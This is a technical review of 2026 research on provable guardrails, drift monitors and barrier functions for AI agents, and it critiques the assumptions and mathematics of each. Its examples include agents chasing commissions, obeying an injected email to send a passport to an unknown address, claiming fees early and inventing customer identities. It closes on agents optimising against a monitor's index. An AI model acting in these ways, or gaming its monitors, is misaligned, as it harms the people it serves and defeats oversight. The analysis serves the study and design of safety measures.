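### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) illustrates another drawback of fixed policies with a self-driving car. Whoever writes the policy must list in advance every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash, without also forbidding a lot of safe driving. This is much harder than saying that the car must not crash. In the paper's alternative, people state what must remain true, and the agent proves before each tool call that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety.

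The main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Commitments, including fees, may never exceed 2,000 euros. The passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an assessor. Both sides chose the assessor, in this example an AI model with a fixed prompt, when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros.

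In the sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then has the Hotel Aurora rated, gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, tries to comply, and fails. It also tries to claim its fee while the visa is still pending. The Airlock rejects these calls because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, not because it detects the commission or the fraudulent email.

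The Airlock forms each of those statements itself. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract's clauses, and let View(s) be the part of the state that the agent can see. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. To make the call after seeing view v, the agent must prove that for every state s in which the contract is running,

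View(s) = v and C(s) ⇒ (some s′ has D(i, s, s′)) and (every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′)).

The last part ensures that nothing that might happen during the call, including things the agent cannot see, breaks a clause. The part before it prevents a vacuous proof. If the model did not cover a particular call, there would be no s′ to check, and "every s′ satisfies C" would automatically be true. For the Aurora booking, the model allows commitments to rise by at most 900 euros from zero, so the proof is one line of arithmetic. With 900 euros already committed, there is no proof for a further booking of up to 1,200 euros, because the total could reach 2,100.

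The state may change while an agent is writing its proof, so the proof must also cover any changes that the Airlock's own upkeep routine could make before the call runs. The Airlock rejects any proof based on a view of the state from before the most recent tool call. If the purchasing agents had shared one Airlock, this rule would have stopped the overspending, because the last order relied on an outdated balance.

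Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests, however malicious. The proof is again by induction, and they have checked it in Lean. It also requires the upkeep routine to be able to keep the clauses true from any compliant state, if necessary by ending the contract safely. The ledger proof didn't need this requirement, because refusing an order can't break a budget. Ignoring every command from the driver of a moving car, however, could well cause a crash.

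The guarantee ensures little progress. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock will have started either the payment or the refund by then, but the family may not get its trip, and an agent that cannot find proofs in time will fail. Ciliberto and colleagues do not measure how often that would happen, and they leave the evaluation of cost and usefulness to later work. Their paper covers one agent under one contract. They leave the purchasing team's situation, in which several agents share resources, to a second paper.

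### From the record to the world

The clauses of the travel contract apply to the Airlock's records. A payment recorded as within budget does not show that the hotel charged no extra fees. To get from records to facts, Ciliberto and colleagues write ρ(w, s) when the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w, and add two conditions. *Fidelity* requires every operation to preserve that relation, so that the records stay valid. *Adequacy* requires that

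ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w),

meaning that whenever a compliant record describes the world, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

For the budget, the solution is to record an upper limit on each charge instead of a price. If the recorded limits add up to 1,900 euros and no hotel can charge more than its limit, actual spending is at most 1,900 euros, which establishes adequacy. But a payment company has to enforce those limits, and a proof about the Airlock can't guarantee that it will. The assumption that it does is the kind of domain knowledge that Jackson and Zave called K.

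Adequacy can fail even when every record is accurate. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match, so an agent could prove every call and still deliver a useless trip. A hotel could also word its description to impress the assessor. The contract guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, not that the hotel is good.

A final condition, isolation, extends the result to every agent. Under this condition, the agent can affect the world, the records and running tools only by making requests. Isolation plays the same role as effect exclusivity in Moon and Varshney's theorem. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest listing every assumption in the contract's safety argument and either assigning it to a named party, such as the payment company, or recording it as a risk that both sides accept. The family then knows whom to ask for evidence, although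 the assumptions may still be false.

### Two more "provable" guardrails

Other papers from 2026 have "provably" in their titles and rely on similar assumptions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the attacker and assumes that it knows all the rules. Before an action runs, the system translates it into logical constraints, and a solver checks whether the action is consistent with a fixed set of safety axioms. The paper also assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the monitor, tamper with the solver or rewrite the axioms.

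They report that no attack succeeded and that the system blocked no legitimate action, but these results come from tests of a small number of scenarios, including a multi-step money transfer, not from a proof. They also argue that because the behaviour of neural networks is undecidable, an agent without such a guardrail must be able to reach a forbidden state. That does not follow, because particular systems can be safe even when the general question is undecidable.

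They also object to asking agents for proofs, because the proof may not match what the agent then does. Ciliberto and colleagues can answer that the Airlock writes the statement to be proved and runs exactly the call it checked. Wu and colleagues' formal model gives each action exactly one outcome, so it cannot represent a payment that may or may not incur a fee. The travel contract's tool models can allow for both possibilities.

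*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) deals directly with several agents. In its opening example, two agents overspend a shared budget of 100,000 dollars by acting at the same time, as the purchasing team did. To prevent this, Sterling lets agents only propose changes. A central component that sees the whole state checks each proposal against a fixed list of invariants, accepts or refuses it, and logs the decision. The theorems state that no proposal can break an invariant and that the log is complete. The abstract describes the system's runs as "guaranteed to be correct", which is a much stronger claim, since a run in which the central component refuses every proposal also preserves the invariants. Human supervisors may also approve changes that break an invariant, so the limit applies to the agents but not to the firm.

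| Work | What the theorem or design is meant to ensure | What has to be true besides |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every effect that the framework emits obeys the policy | All effects pass through the framework; the policy captures what people want; Dafny, its compiler and the code that reads the model's output work correctly |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The clauses hold at every instant | The tool models cover everything that can happen during a call; the records describe the world; the clauses are adequate; the agent is isolated |
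| Wu and colleagues | No action that runs leads to a state that breaks the axioms | The agent cannot bypass the monitor or alter the solver or the axioms; the translation into logic is faithful |
| Sterling | No agent's proposal breaks an invariant, and the log records every decision | The invariants express the real policy; the surrounding software works and reports outside events accurately |

No entry in the right-hand column concerns the agent's intentions. All four designs need a complete barrier and a specification that captures what people want, so a developer who cites one of these theorems for a product has to supply evidence that the product has both.

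### How well agents work under enforcement

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing limits on agents. They searched for studies in May 2026, and the 38 include none of the four papers in the table. They consider specification the main bottleneck. On the Planetarium benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for planning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations matched the meaning of the description. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent.

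These figures are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on an easier task, in which they received the formal description of the domain and had to translate only the goal. They handled between 92 and 96 per cent of 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the right answer was to say so, but each model produced a formal goal for two to four of those 45. That kind of error is dangerous in a safety contract, because the system would enforce, without exception, a clause that does not mean what its author asked for.

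In one study, a checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in the literature they reviewed, and say it shows that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely and correctly.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), does not support that summary. It ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. It compared agents without a checker to agents whose actions needed approval from a second copy of the same model. The table shows the share of tasks completed safely and correctly.

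| Model and setting | No checker | Checker with the company's rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Agents succeeded safely just as rarely without the checker, so blocking was not the reason. The study found that the checker increased computation, with agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

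The 94 per cent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop and counts individual proposals, but a single unsafe action that gets through makes the whole conversation unsafe. In the same setting, agents with the rule-based checker completed 21.5 per cent of tasks, and almost all of those (20.9 per cent of all tasks) included a violation. Most violations there involved invented identifiers. In one conversation without a checker, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted the name and opened an account.

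A language model that approves or rejects actions is a much weaker barrier than those in the theorems. This one let an action through after three rejections, though this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of conversations. Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary code should instead refuse any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup. This rule refers only to actions and recorded states, so Moon and Varshney's method could in principle prove that a framework enforces it. The rule would stop the agent from inventing customers, but it would not improve the help that customers receive.

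Enforcement need not make agents less useful, either. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a permitted action while it is still writing its request. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and the share of useful work from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The difference may be that Agent-C gives the model a permitted next step, whereas after a bare refusal the model must find one itself, which the small models in the other study rarely managed.

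Dantas and colleagues also argue that a monitor that checks one action at a time cannot reason about the agent's future actions. Such a monitor can still enforce a rule that something must never happen, as long as every action it permits preserves an invariant that excludes it. But it cannot guarantee that the agent will complete its task, because a series of individually permitted actions can leave the agent unable to finish.

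Dantas and colleagues grade the review's evidence with GRADE, a scheme from medicine that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Of nine principal claims, seven receive the lowest rating, "very low", which means that better studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. These include the translation figures from Planetarium, the cost of enforcement and the reports of 100 per cent compliance. Two claims are rated "moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark, and that models write grammatically valid formulas in temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time. The ratings are generous, because the review starts every claim at "high", while GRADE's own rules start observational studies at "low". They apply to measurements; a machine-checked theorem does not need replication in the same way. But measurement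 is needed to establish whether all of an installed system's effects pass through the verified interface, and none of the nine claims addresses this.

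## Proving that a drift index stays bounded

A verified payment tool can stop a particular order, but some unwanted changes in behaviour are gradual and break no rule on any one day. Over several months, the purchasing agents might compare fewer prices or send the office manager vaguer reports. Some researchers therefore compute a drift index and try to prove that it stays below a limit.

The Drift Bounds Theorem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a detailed example of a proof that drift stays bounded. Later papers describe this work in strong terms. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) attributes "strict drift limits" to the contracts, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits the framework with "per-agent behavioural assurances". The central mathematics is correct, but the theorem is about an equation and applies to agents only if their drift follows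 it.

### A drift score for the purchasing team

A behavioural contract is a list of constraints that software checks at every step while an agent runs. The drift score D reflects both the constraints that the agent is violating and changes in its mix of actions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the framework and give default weights:

D = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × J.

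Here C is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is violating at the current step. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the mix of recent actions, P, with a reference mix, Q, from a session in which the agent complied with its contract. If M is the average of P and Q, then

J = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the kinds of action. J is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

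Suppose the purchasing team's contract has ten equally weighted constraints and the team is violating one of them, so C = 0.1. In the reference session, half of the team's actions were price checks and half were orders, but recently only a fifth have been price checks. J is then about 0.073, and D = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.073 = 0.089. D always lies between 0 and 1 because it is a weighted average of C and J, which both lie in that range.

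### From an equation to a bound

The proof starts by assuming that drift obeys

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Drift D tends to rise at a steady rate α. Enforcement reduces it at the rate γD, which increases with drift. The last term adds noise of size σ, where W is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random movement. The equation defines the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists have studied since 1930.

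To find the long-run mean, write m for the average value of D. The noise averages out to zero, so m changes at the rate α − γm. It rises while it is below α/γ, falls while it is above, and settles at

m = α/γ.

For the variance, let e be the distance of D from α/γ, and v the average of e². Over a very short time h, the pull shrinks e to (1 − γh)e, and the noise adds an independent random amount with variance σ²h. The new average of e² is therefore about v − 2γhv + σ²h, which means that v changes at the rate σ² − 2γv. It stops changing at

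v = σ²/(2γ).

Bhardwaj reaches the same result with Itô's formula, the rule for differentiating functions of a noisy process. In the long run, D has a normal distribution with this mean and variance. The theorem also gives an upper bound of exp(−γx²/σ²) on the chance that D exceeds its mean by more than x.

Take α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05 as an illustration. The mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.079. A drift of 0.2 is about 1.26 standard deviations above the mean, so D exceeds it about 10 per cent of the time. (The theorem's simpler formula gives a looser limit of 45 per cent.)

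Zero is just as far below the mean, so the equation also makes D negative about 10 per cent of the time, although D cannot be negative. Bhardwaj calls this probability negligible for well-designed contracts, where the standard deviation is small compared with the mean. But stronger enforcement lowers the mean faster than the standard deviation, so the equation fits worse as enforcement gets stronger. If γ rises to 0.8 in the example, the mean falls to 0.025 and the equation makes D negative about 26 per cent of the time. Adding a barrier at zero would remove the negative values, but with the original γ of 0.2 it would also raise the long-run mean from 0.1 to about 0.116, so α/γ would understate the drift.

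There are other reasons to doubt that a real drift score follows the equation. The equation's path is continuous, but one new violation among ten constraints makes D jump by 0.06. J is computed from a sliding window of recent actions, so successive values share most of their data, while the equation's noise is independent from one moment to the next. A supplier who sends increasingly misleading messages would make α rise over time. The two papers also define D differently. The first applies the equation to the divergence J alone, and a bound on J does not limit the share of constraints violated. The sequel applies the equation to the whole score.

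### "Expected drift below 1"

The main design rule is that γ should exceed α. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, a contract that meets this rule "holds expected drift below 1 indefinitely". This bound is practically vacuous because D can never exceed 1, whatever the agents do. A team that violated every constraint at every step, but kept its reference mix of actions, would have a drift of 0.6 and satisfy the bound. If γ is smaller than α, the equation predicts an average drift above 1, which is impossible. The rule therefore shows when the equation could make sense, but gives almost no information about whether the agents behave well.

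A designer can get a more useful bound by choosing a smaller limit for D. In the example, Bhardwaj's formula gives a γ of about 0.36 for keeping D below 0.2 at least 95 per cent of the time. (A simplified version of the formula adds two terms with different units, so its answer depends on whether the designer counts time in steps or minutes.) To use the formula, the designer needs good estimates of α and σ and has to know how much changing the checks or corrections would alter γ.

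Bhardwaj also tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models and reports a long-run drift bound below 0.27. This is much more informative than a limit of 1, but it covers only the models and scenarios tested. The theorem can extend it to longer runs or new conditions only if the equation and its three constants still hold there.

The framework also sets hard constraints, such as spending limits, and the purchasing team's budget rule would be one. A single violation of a hard constraint is a breach, however low the drift score D is. A contract can require at least a stated probability that a whole session passes without such a breach. A claim that a system meets this requirement is a behavioural bound with a stated probability and time span.

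The drift theorem does not prove that agents meet this requirement, so the evidence has to come from the enforcement software or from tests. In Bhardwaj's tests, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 per cent. Even a small failure rate per step adds up over a long session. The framework allows later correction for soft constraints, such as keeping a professional tone, but correction does not undo a breach of a hard constraint.

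### A contraction bound for conversations

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that gradually depart from a user's goal during a conversation. At each turn, the researchers compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Their index, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and has no upper limit, so a proof that it stays below some number would not be trivial.

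They assume that drift has an equilibrium level, D\*, and that each turn multiplies the distance from it by a factor λ smaller than 1. Mathematicians call this a contraction. Random noise can then add at most ε per turn. Earlier noise keeps shrinking, so the total contribution is at most ε(1 + λ + λ² + …), which equals ε/(1 − λ). The paper also subtracts the average effect of reminders about the goal, δ̄, and arrives at

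|Dₜ − D\*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ).

If λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and there are no reminders, drift eventually stays within 2 of D\*. With reminders of average strength 1.5, the bound on that distance approaches −1, but a distance cannot be negative. The formula wrongly treats every reminder as reducing the distance from D\*. A reminder lowers D, so if D is already below D\*, the reminder moves it further away. The formula therefore fails when δ̄ exceeds ε, which is the case Dongre and colleagues use to explain how strong reminders help. They call the result "illustrative rather than universal".

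To look for a pull towards equilibrium, they fitted a straight line to the change in drift from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force. All six of their fits have negative slopes, and four lie between −0.95 and −1.26. But b would be −1 even if drift at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed level, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The slopes are only weak evidence against a steady build-up of drift, because the conversations had eight turns, giving seven changes, and a series that short can easily produce a negative slope even if nothing pulls drift back.

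In one case, the fitted line contradicts the theory. For Meta's model LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b is −2.444, so each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.444. A distance of 1 becomes −1.44 and then 2.09, growing in size each turn instead of contracting. For the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, reminders raised the estimated equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7.

The direct measurements are more useful than the bound. In simulated customer-service conversations with three open models, reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. This supports using reminders with those models but does not guarantee a limit on divergence.

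### A ceiling on the share of violations

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, considers a different index, the long-run share of steps at which agents violate a norm. The agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and are not language models. When a monitor raises an alarm, a supervisor reduces the rewards of the agents that seem responsible. The theorem says that the share of violations is then at most

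αH/(λH − g_max).

Here α is the monitor's false-alarm rate, λ is the size of a penalty, H is the number of steps it lasts, and g_max is the most an adversary can gain per step. The theorem requires λH > g_max.

With α = 0.05, H = 25, g_max = 1 and λ = 1, the formula gives about 5.2 per cent. With λ = 0.05, the condition still holds, but the formula gives 500 per cent, which does not rule anything out.

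The result also depends on the unit of reward. If λ and g_max are amounts in euros, converting them to cents multiplies both by 100 and reduces the limit from 5.2 to 0.052 per cent, although the agents have not changed. With small enough units, anyone could "prove" a limit as close to zero as they liked, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The error occurs where the proof subtracts an amount of reward from a number of violations. A later formula for the smallest sufficient penalty also contains an algebra mistake. For a target of 10 per cent and the same values of α, H and g_max, it gives 0.9, but rearranging the theorem correctly gives 0.54.

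Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations. The table shows the share of violations in a game in which agents compete for a limited resource.

| Number of agents | No supervisor | Penalties only | Full framework | Hard limit on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.634 | 0.000 |

Penalties alone made almost no difference, even though the theorem is about penalties. The improvement came from another part of the framework, which patches an agent's software to restrict its actions. A hard limit prevented every violation by construction and produced the highest total reward in this game. These results favour building a limit into the software that carries out actions, as in the proofs about payment tools and agent frameworks.

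### Feedback from a drift monitor

*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that uses a monitor to estimate how far agents have departed from their approved behaviour, and restricts risky actions more as the estimate rises. According to its theorem, this feedback eventually keeps the estimate at or below ε_b/(Kη), where ε_b bounds the monitor's bias, and K and η bound the strength of the response.

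The proof assumes that each round multiplies drift by ρ = 1 − Kη and adds at most ε_b. If so, drift settles no higher than ε_b/(1 − ρ), which is the stated bound. But K and η are only upper limits on the response. A system that never responds satisfies both limits, and nothing reduces its drift. The stated conditions therefore do not imply that drift contracts by a factor of ρ each round, which has to be a separate assumption.

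The experiment used ten traces of 1,000 steps each. Without feedback, the long-run estimate was 0.419, and with feedback it was 0.128. This is a large reduction, but the constants do not support the paper's claim that it agrees with the theory:

- K and η are both 0.50, so ρ is 0.75, while the paper prints 0.70.
- The two drift levels have a ratio of about 0.31, which the paper says is roughly ρ². In fact, ρ² is 0.56, or 0.49 with the printed value.
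- The theorem's bound is 4ε_b, but the paper does not report ε_b. Any value from 0.032 upwards would be consistent with the measured 0.128, and any value from 0.25 upwards would put the bound at 1 or more, the top of the index's range.

The experiment shows that feedback lowered the index in these traces. It does not test the predicted limit.

### An index with no proved bound

*Agent Drift* proves no such theorem for its Agent Stability Index. The index is a weighted average of twelve measures in four groups: consistency of responses (30 per cent), use of tools (25), coordination between agents (25) and behavioural boundaries (20). It equals 1 when behaviour is perfectly stable. The paper counts a system as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

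All of the paper's data come from 847 simulated workflows, based on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. In the simulation, drifting systems complete 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones. These figures follow from the way the simulation represents agents, and do not measure how often real systems drift. Bhardwaj nevertheless cites the paper as establishing that "drift is a real and quantifiable problem".

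| Work | Proved | Assumed | Fitted or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | The long-run mean and spread of the equation | Real drift follows the equation, with constant α, γ and σ | Drift and compliance in 1,980 test sessions |
| Dongre and colleagues | Without reminders, a contraction with limited noise stays near its equilibrium | Each turn reduces the distance from equilibrium | Slopes from eight-turn conversations; the effect of reminders |
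| Alqithami | No valid limit on the share of violations, because the proof mixes units | Penalties outweigh an adversary's gains and change what agents do | Violations in simulated games |
| Fernandez | A contraction with limited bias settles below a limit | Feedback produces that contraction | Drift in ten traces, with and without feedback |
| *Agent Drift* | Nothing | The simulation resembles real agents | Nothing from real agents; scores from simulated workflows |

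These works also differ on how drift develops. In the simulations of *Agent Drift*, it accelerates, with the stability index falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Dongre and colleagues found that drift fluctuated around a roughly constant level, though they studied only short conversations. In Bhardwaj's equation, drift rises at a constant rate without enforcement and levels off with it. If drift in real agents accelerates, an α estimated from their first weeks will be too low later on, and so will the predicted long-run mean. Developers could check this by estimating α, γ and σ from part of a long record of deployed agents, then comparing the equation's predictions with the rest. For example, if the equation predicts that D will exceed 0.2 for 10 per cent of the time, D should exceed 0.2 for roughly 10 per cent of the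 remaining record.

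## When a bound on an index is a bound on behaviour

Even if the drift equation passed that test, the office manager would know only that drift scores will probably stay low. Whether the purchasing team behaves acceptably depends on what kinds of behaviour produce a low score.

### The condition

An index f assigns a number f(x) to each state x of a system. Let c be the limit and A the set of acceptable states. (For a rule about a whole month, such as the budget rule, the state has to include the month's running total.) A proof that f stays at or below c bounds behaviour if three conditions hold:

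- *Inclusion*: every state with f(x) ≤ c belongs to A.
- *Measurement*: the number that the monitor reports is the f in the theorem.
- *Dynamics*: the deployed system changes only in the ways that the theorem assumes.

If the dynamics condition holds, the theorem applies to the deployed system, so every state the system reaches has f(x) ≤ c. By the inclusion condition, each of those states is in A. The measurement condition matters because developers estimate the theorem's constants from the monitor's readings, and enforcement software reacts to the same readings. If the theorem guarantees f(x) ≤ c only with some probability, the conclusion that the system stays in A holds only with that probability.

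Measurement fails if, for example, the theorem covers every moment but the monitor computes the score only on the hour. A violation from 10.05 to 10.50 would be missed. Small errors are easier to handle. If a reading can be wrong by at most 0.02, the developer can keep the true score at or below 0.2 by requiring readings of 0.18 or less.

The assumed dynamics may no longer hold if the surroundings change. In the earlier drift example, if misleading messages from suppliers double α, the long-run mean rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and drift exceeds 0.2 half the time instead of 10 per cent of the time.

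Inclusion has the same form as the adequacy condition for the travel contract, except that it uses a number instead of a list of clauses. Inclusion concerns what the index means, so no theorem about how the index changes can establish it.

### Averages that hide a breach

Suppose the purchasing team's contract has 50 equally weighted constraints, one of which forbids the agents to empty the firm's bank account. The default drift score of Bhardwaj and colleagues gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of constraints that the agents are violating. Emptying the account violates one constraint, which adds 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 to the score. If the mix of actions stays the same, a limit of 0.2 on the score allows the team to violate up to 16 constraints at once.

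A limit below 0.012 would rule out even a single violation, but the team would exceed it all the time for harmless reasons. In the earlier example, a shift from price checks to orders added 0.029 by itself.

Larger weights help only a little. A single violation can push the score above 0.2 only if its constraint carries more than a third of the total weight. At most two constraints can carry that much, so a contract that must exclude three catastrophic violations needs a separate check for at least one of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues do check hard constraints separately, so this is a problem only when someone cites the drift score alone as evidence of safety.

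Their framework also has a reliability index, which combines compliance (35 per cent), stability (25), resilience under stress (20) and a term for past violations (20). The last term is 1/(1 + E), where E is the number of violation events. An agent with perfect scores on the other three terms scores 0.9 after one violation and 0.802 after 99, so a guarantee that the index stays above 0.8 would not limit the number of violations.

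Averaging over agents has the same effect. Suppose 999 agents have a drift of 0.05 and one rogue agent has the maximum of 1. The rogue raises the mean only from 0.05 to about 0.051. A limit of 0.2 on the mean would still hold if 157 of the 1,000 agents were rogue. A limit on the largest score would expose each rogue, but would not cover harm that several agents cause together.

### Means, tails and rates

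A bound on an expected value limits how often large values can occur, but often only weakly. Markov's inequality gives the limit. If X is never negative and a is positive, then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a,

where E[X] is the mean of X. The reason is that values of a or more contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a) to the mean. Knowing only that the team spends 1,917 euros a month on average, the manager can conclude that it reaches 2,000 euros in at most 96 per cent of months. To get that figure down to 1 per cent from the mean alone, average spending would have to be 20 euros.

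Developers can get much tighter limits by assuming more. For the earlier drift example, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.00625, the table shows the largest possible chance that drift is at least 0.5 at a given moment.

| What the developer knows or assumes | Chance of a drift of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|
| The mean, and that drift is never negative | At most 20 per cent |
| The mean and the variance | At most 3.8 per cent |
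| The mean, the variance and a normal distribution | About 1 in 5 million |

The last figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which ordinary data cannot confirm so far from the mean. Even if the equation is exactly right, the drift score will with probability 1 eventually exceed 0.5, or any other level, because the noise never dies down.

A limit on the long-run rate of violations is even looser. A system that keeps its long-run share of violations at 2.5 per cent may commit 25,000 of them in a million steps. The limit doesn't restrict how serious the violations are or when they occur, so all of the first million steps could be violations if the share fell later. In Alqithami's definition, a step counts as one violation whether one agent breaks the norm or a hundred do.

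### A bad reference session

The drift score compares the agents' mix of actions with a compliant reference session, but "compliant" means only that the session met the constraints someone wrote down. Suppose no constraint covers price checks, and the team was careless in the reference session, with price checks making up only a fifth of its actions. The comparison adds nothing to the score if the team stays careless, but adds 0.029 if the team improves so that half of its actions are price checks, because the measure is symmetric and counts an improvement as much as the equivalent decline.

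Updating the reference can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the share of price checks falls by five percentage points a month, from 50 to 5 per cent, and the firm recalibrates every month. Each monthly change adds less than 0.003 to the score, but the total change would add 0.082 if measured against the original session.

The mix of actions also leaves out their content. If an agent sends the manager as many reports as before but now fills them with false statements, its mix and score stay the same.

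### Barrier functions

Control engineers, who design the software that steers robots and vehicles, can build inclusion into the index. They construct a function h that is negative in every unsafe state, so any state x with h(x) ≥ 0 is safe. The function measures a safety margin, so higher values are better. They then show that h never falls below zero as the system runs.

For a system that moves in steps, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition

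h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ),

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. The proof takes two lines. If h(x₀) ≥ 0, then h(x₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(x₀) ≥ 0, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. So h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(x₀) ≥ 0 for all t, and the system never enters an unsafe state.

The invariant for the shared ledger is a simple case. Let the margin h be 2,000 euros minus the orders placed and the open reservations. With η = 1, the condition requires only that h stay at or above zero, which is what the ledger checks. With η = 0.5, a reservation may use at most half of the remaining margin, so successive reservations could be for 1,000, 500 and 250 euros. With η = 0, the margin may never shrink, so the team can't buy anything.

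*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a system that moves continuously, the theorem requires only that h not be falling when it reaches zero. Some later methods required h never to fall anywhere in the safe set, which was stricter than necessary. The modern version lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In practice, software changes the ordinary controller's chosen action only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. The paper also gives a converse. If any controller can keep the system inside a bounded safe set with well-behaved edges, then h satisfies the barrier condition there.

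The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The function h is negative in every unsafe state, and the system starts with h at or above zero.
- In every state with h ≥ 0, some available action satisfies the inequality.
- The equations of motion and the sensor readings are accurate.
- The controller acts at every step, and nothing else moves the system.

The second of these is easy to get wrong. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If h is the distance to an obstacle, it is still positive at 50 metres, when a crash is already unavoidable. Defining h as the distance minus the stopping distance solves the problem. For the same reason, the ledger's invariant had to count reservations as well as orders.

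Errors in the equations weaken the guarantee by an amount that engineers can calculate. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the original. In the step-by-step version, if a disturbance can reduce h by at most δ per step, h never falls below −δ/η. With disturbances of 1 centimetre and η = 0.1, a robot could cross the boundary by up to 10 centimetres, so its designer should draw the boundary 10 centimetres further in. Ames and colleagues add that the controller steers a system back after noise pushes it out.

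By 2019, engineers had applied barrier functions to cars, quadrotor drones, walking robots and groups of robots. In a group, the usual aim is to prevent collisions, and each pair of robots can have its own function, such as the distance between them minus a minimum distance. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, and every pair's function must stay at or above zero, which is the same as requiring the smallest value to stay at or above zero. Bounding the average value would not be enough, because the average can stay positive even when two robots collide.

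The states of these systems are positions and speeds, which follow known equations of motion. The method also works for a budget because a ledger is just as easy to describe. But nobody has a function that is negative for every manipulative message an agent could write, or equations for how a conversation will develop.

### Agents optimised against the index

If inclusion holds, no harmful behaviour has a good score, so an agent cannot find any by searching. If the index only tends to accompany good behaviour, an agent may find harmful behaviour that scores well. This can happen when developers train agents to improve the index, or when agents pursue another goal and the limit on the index is the only restriction on how they do it.

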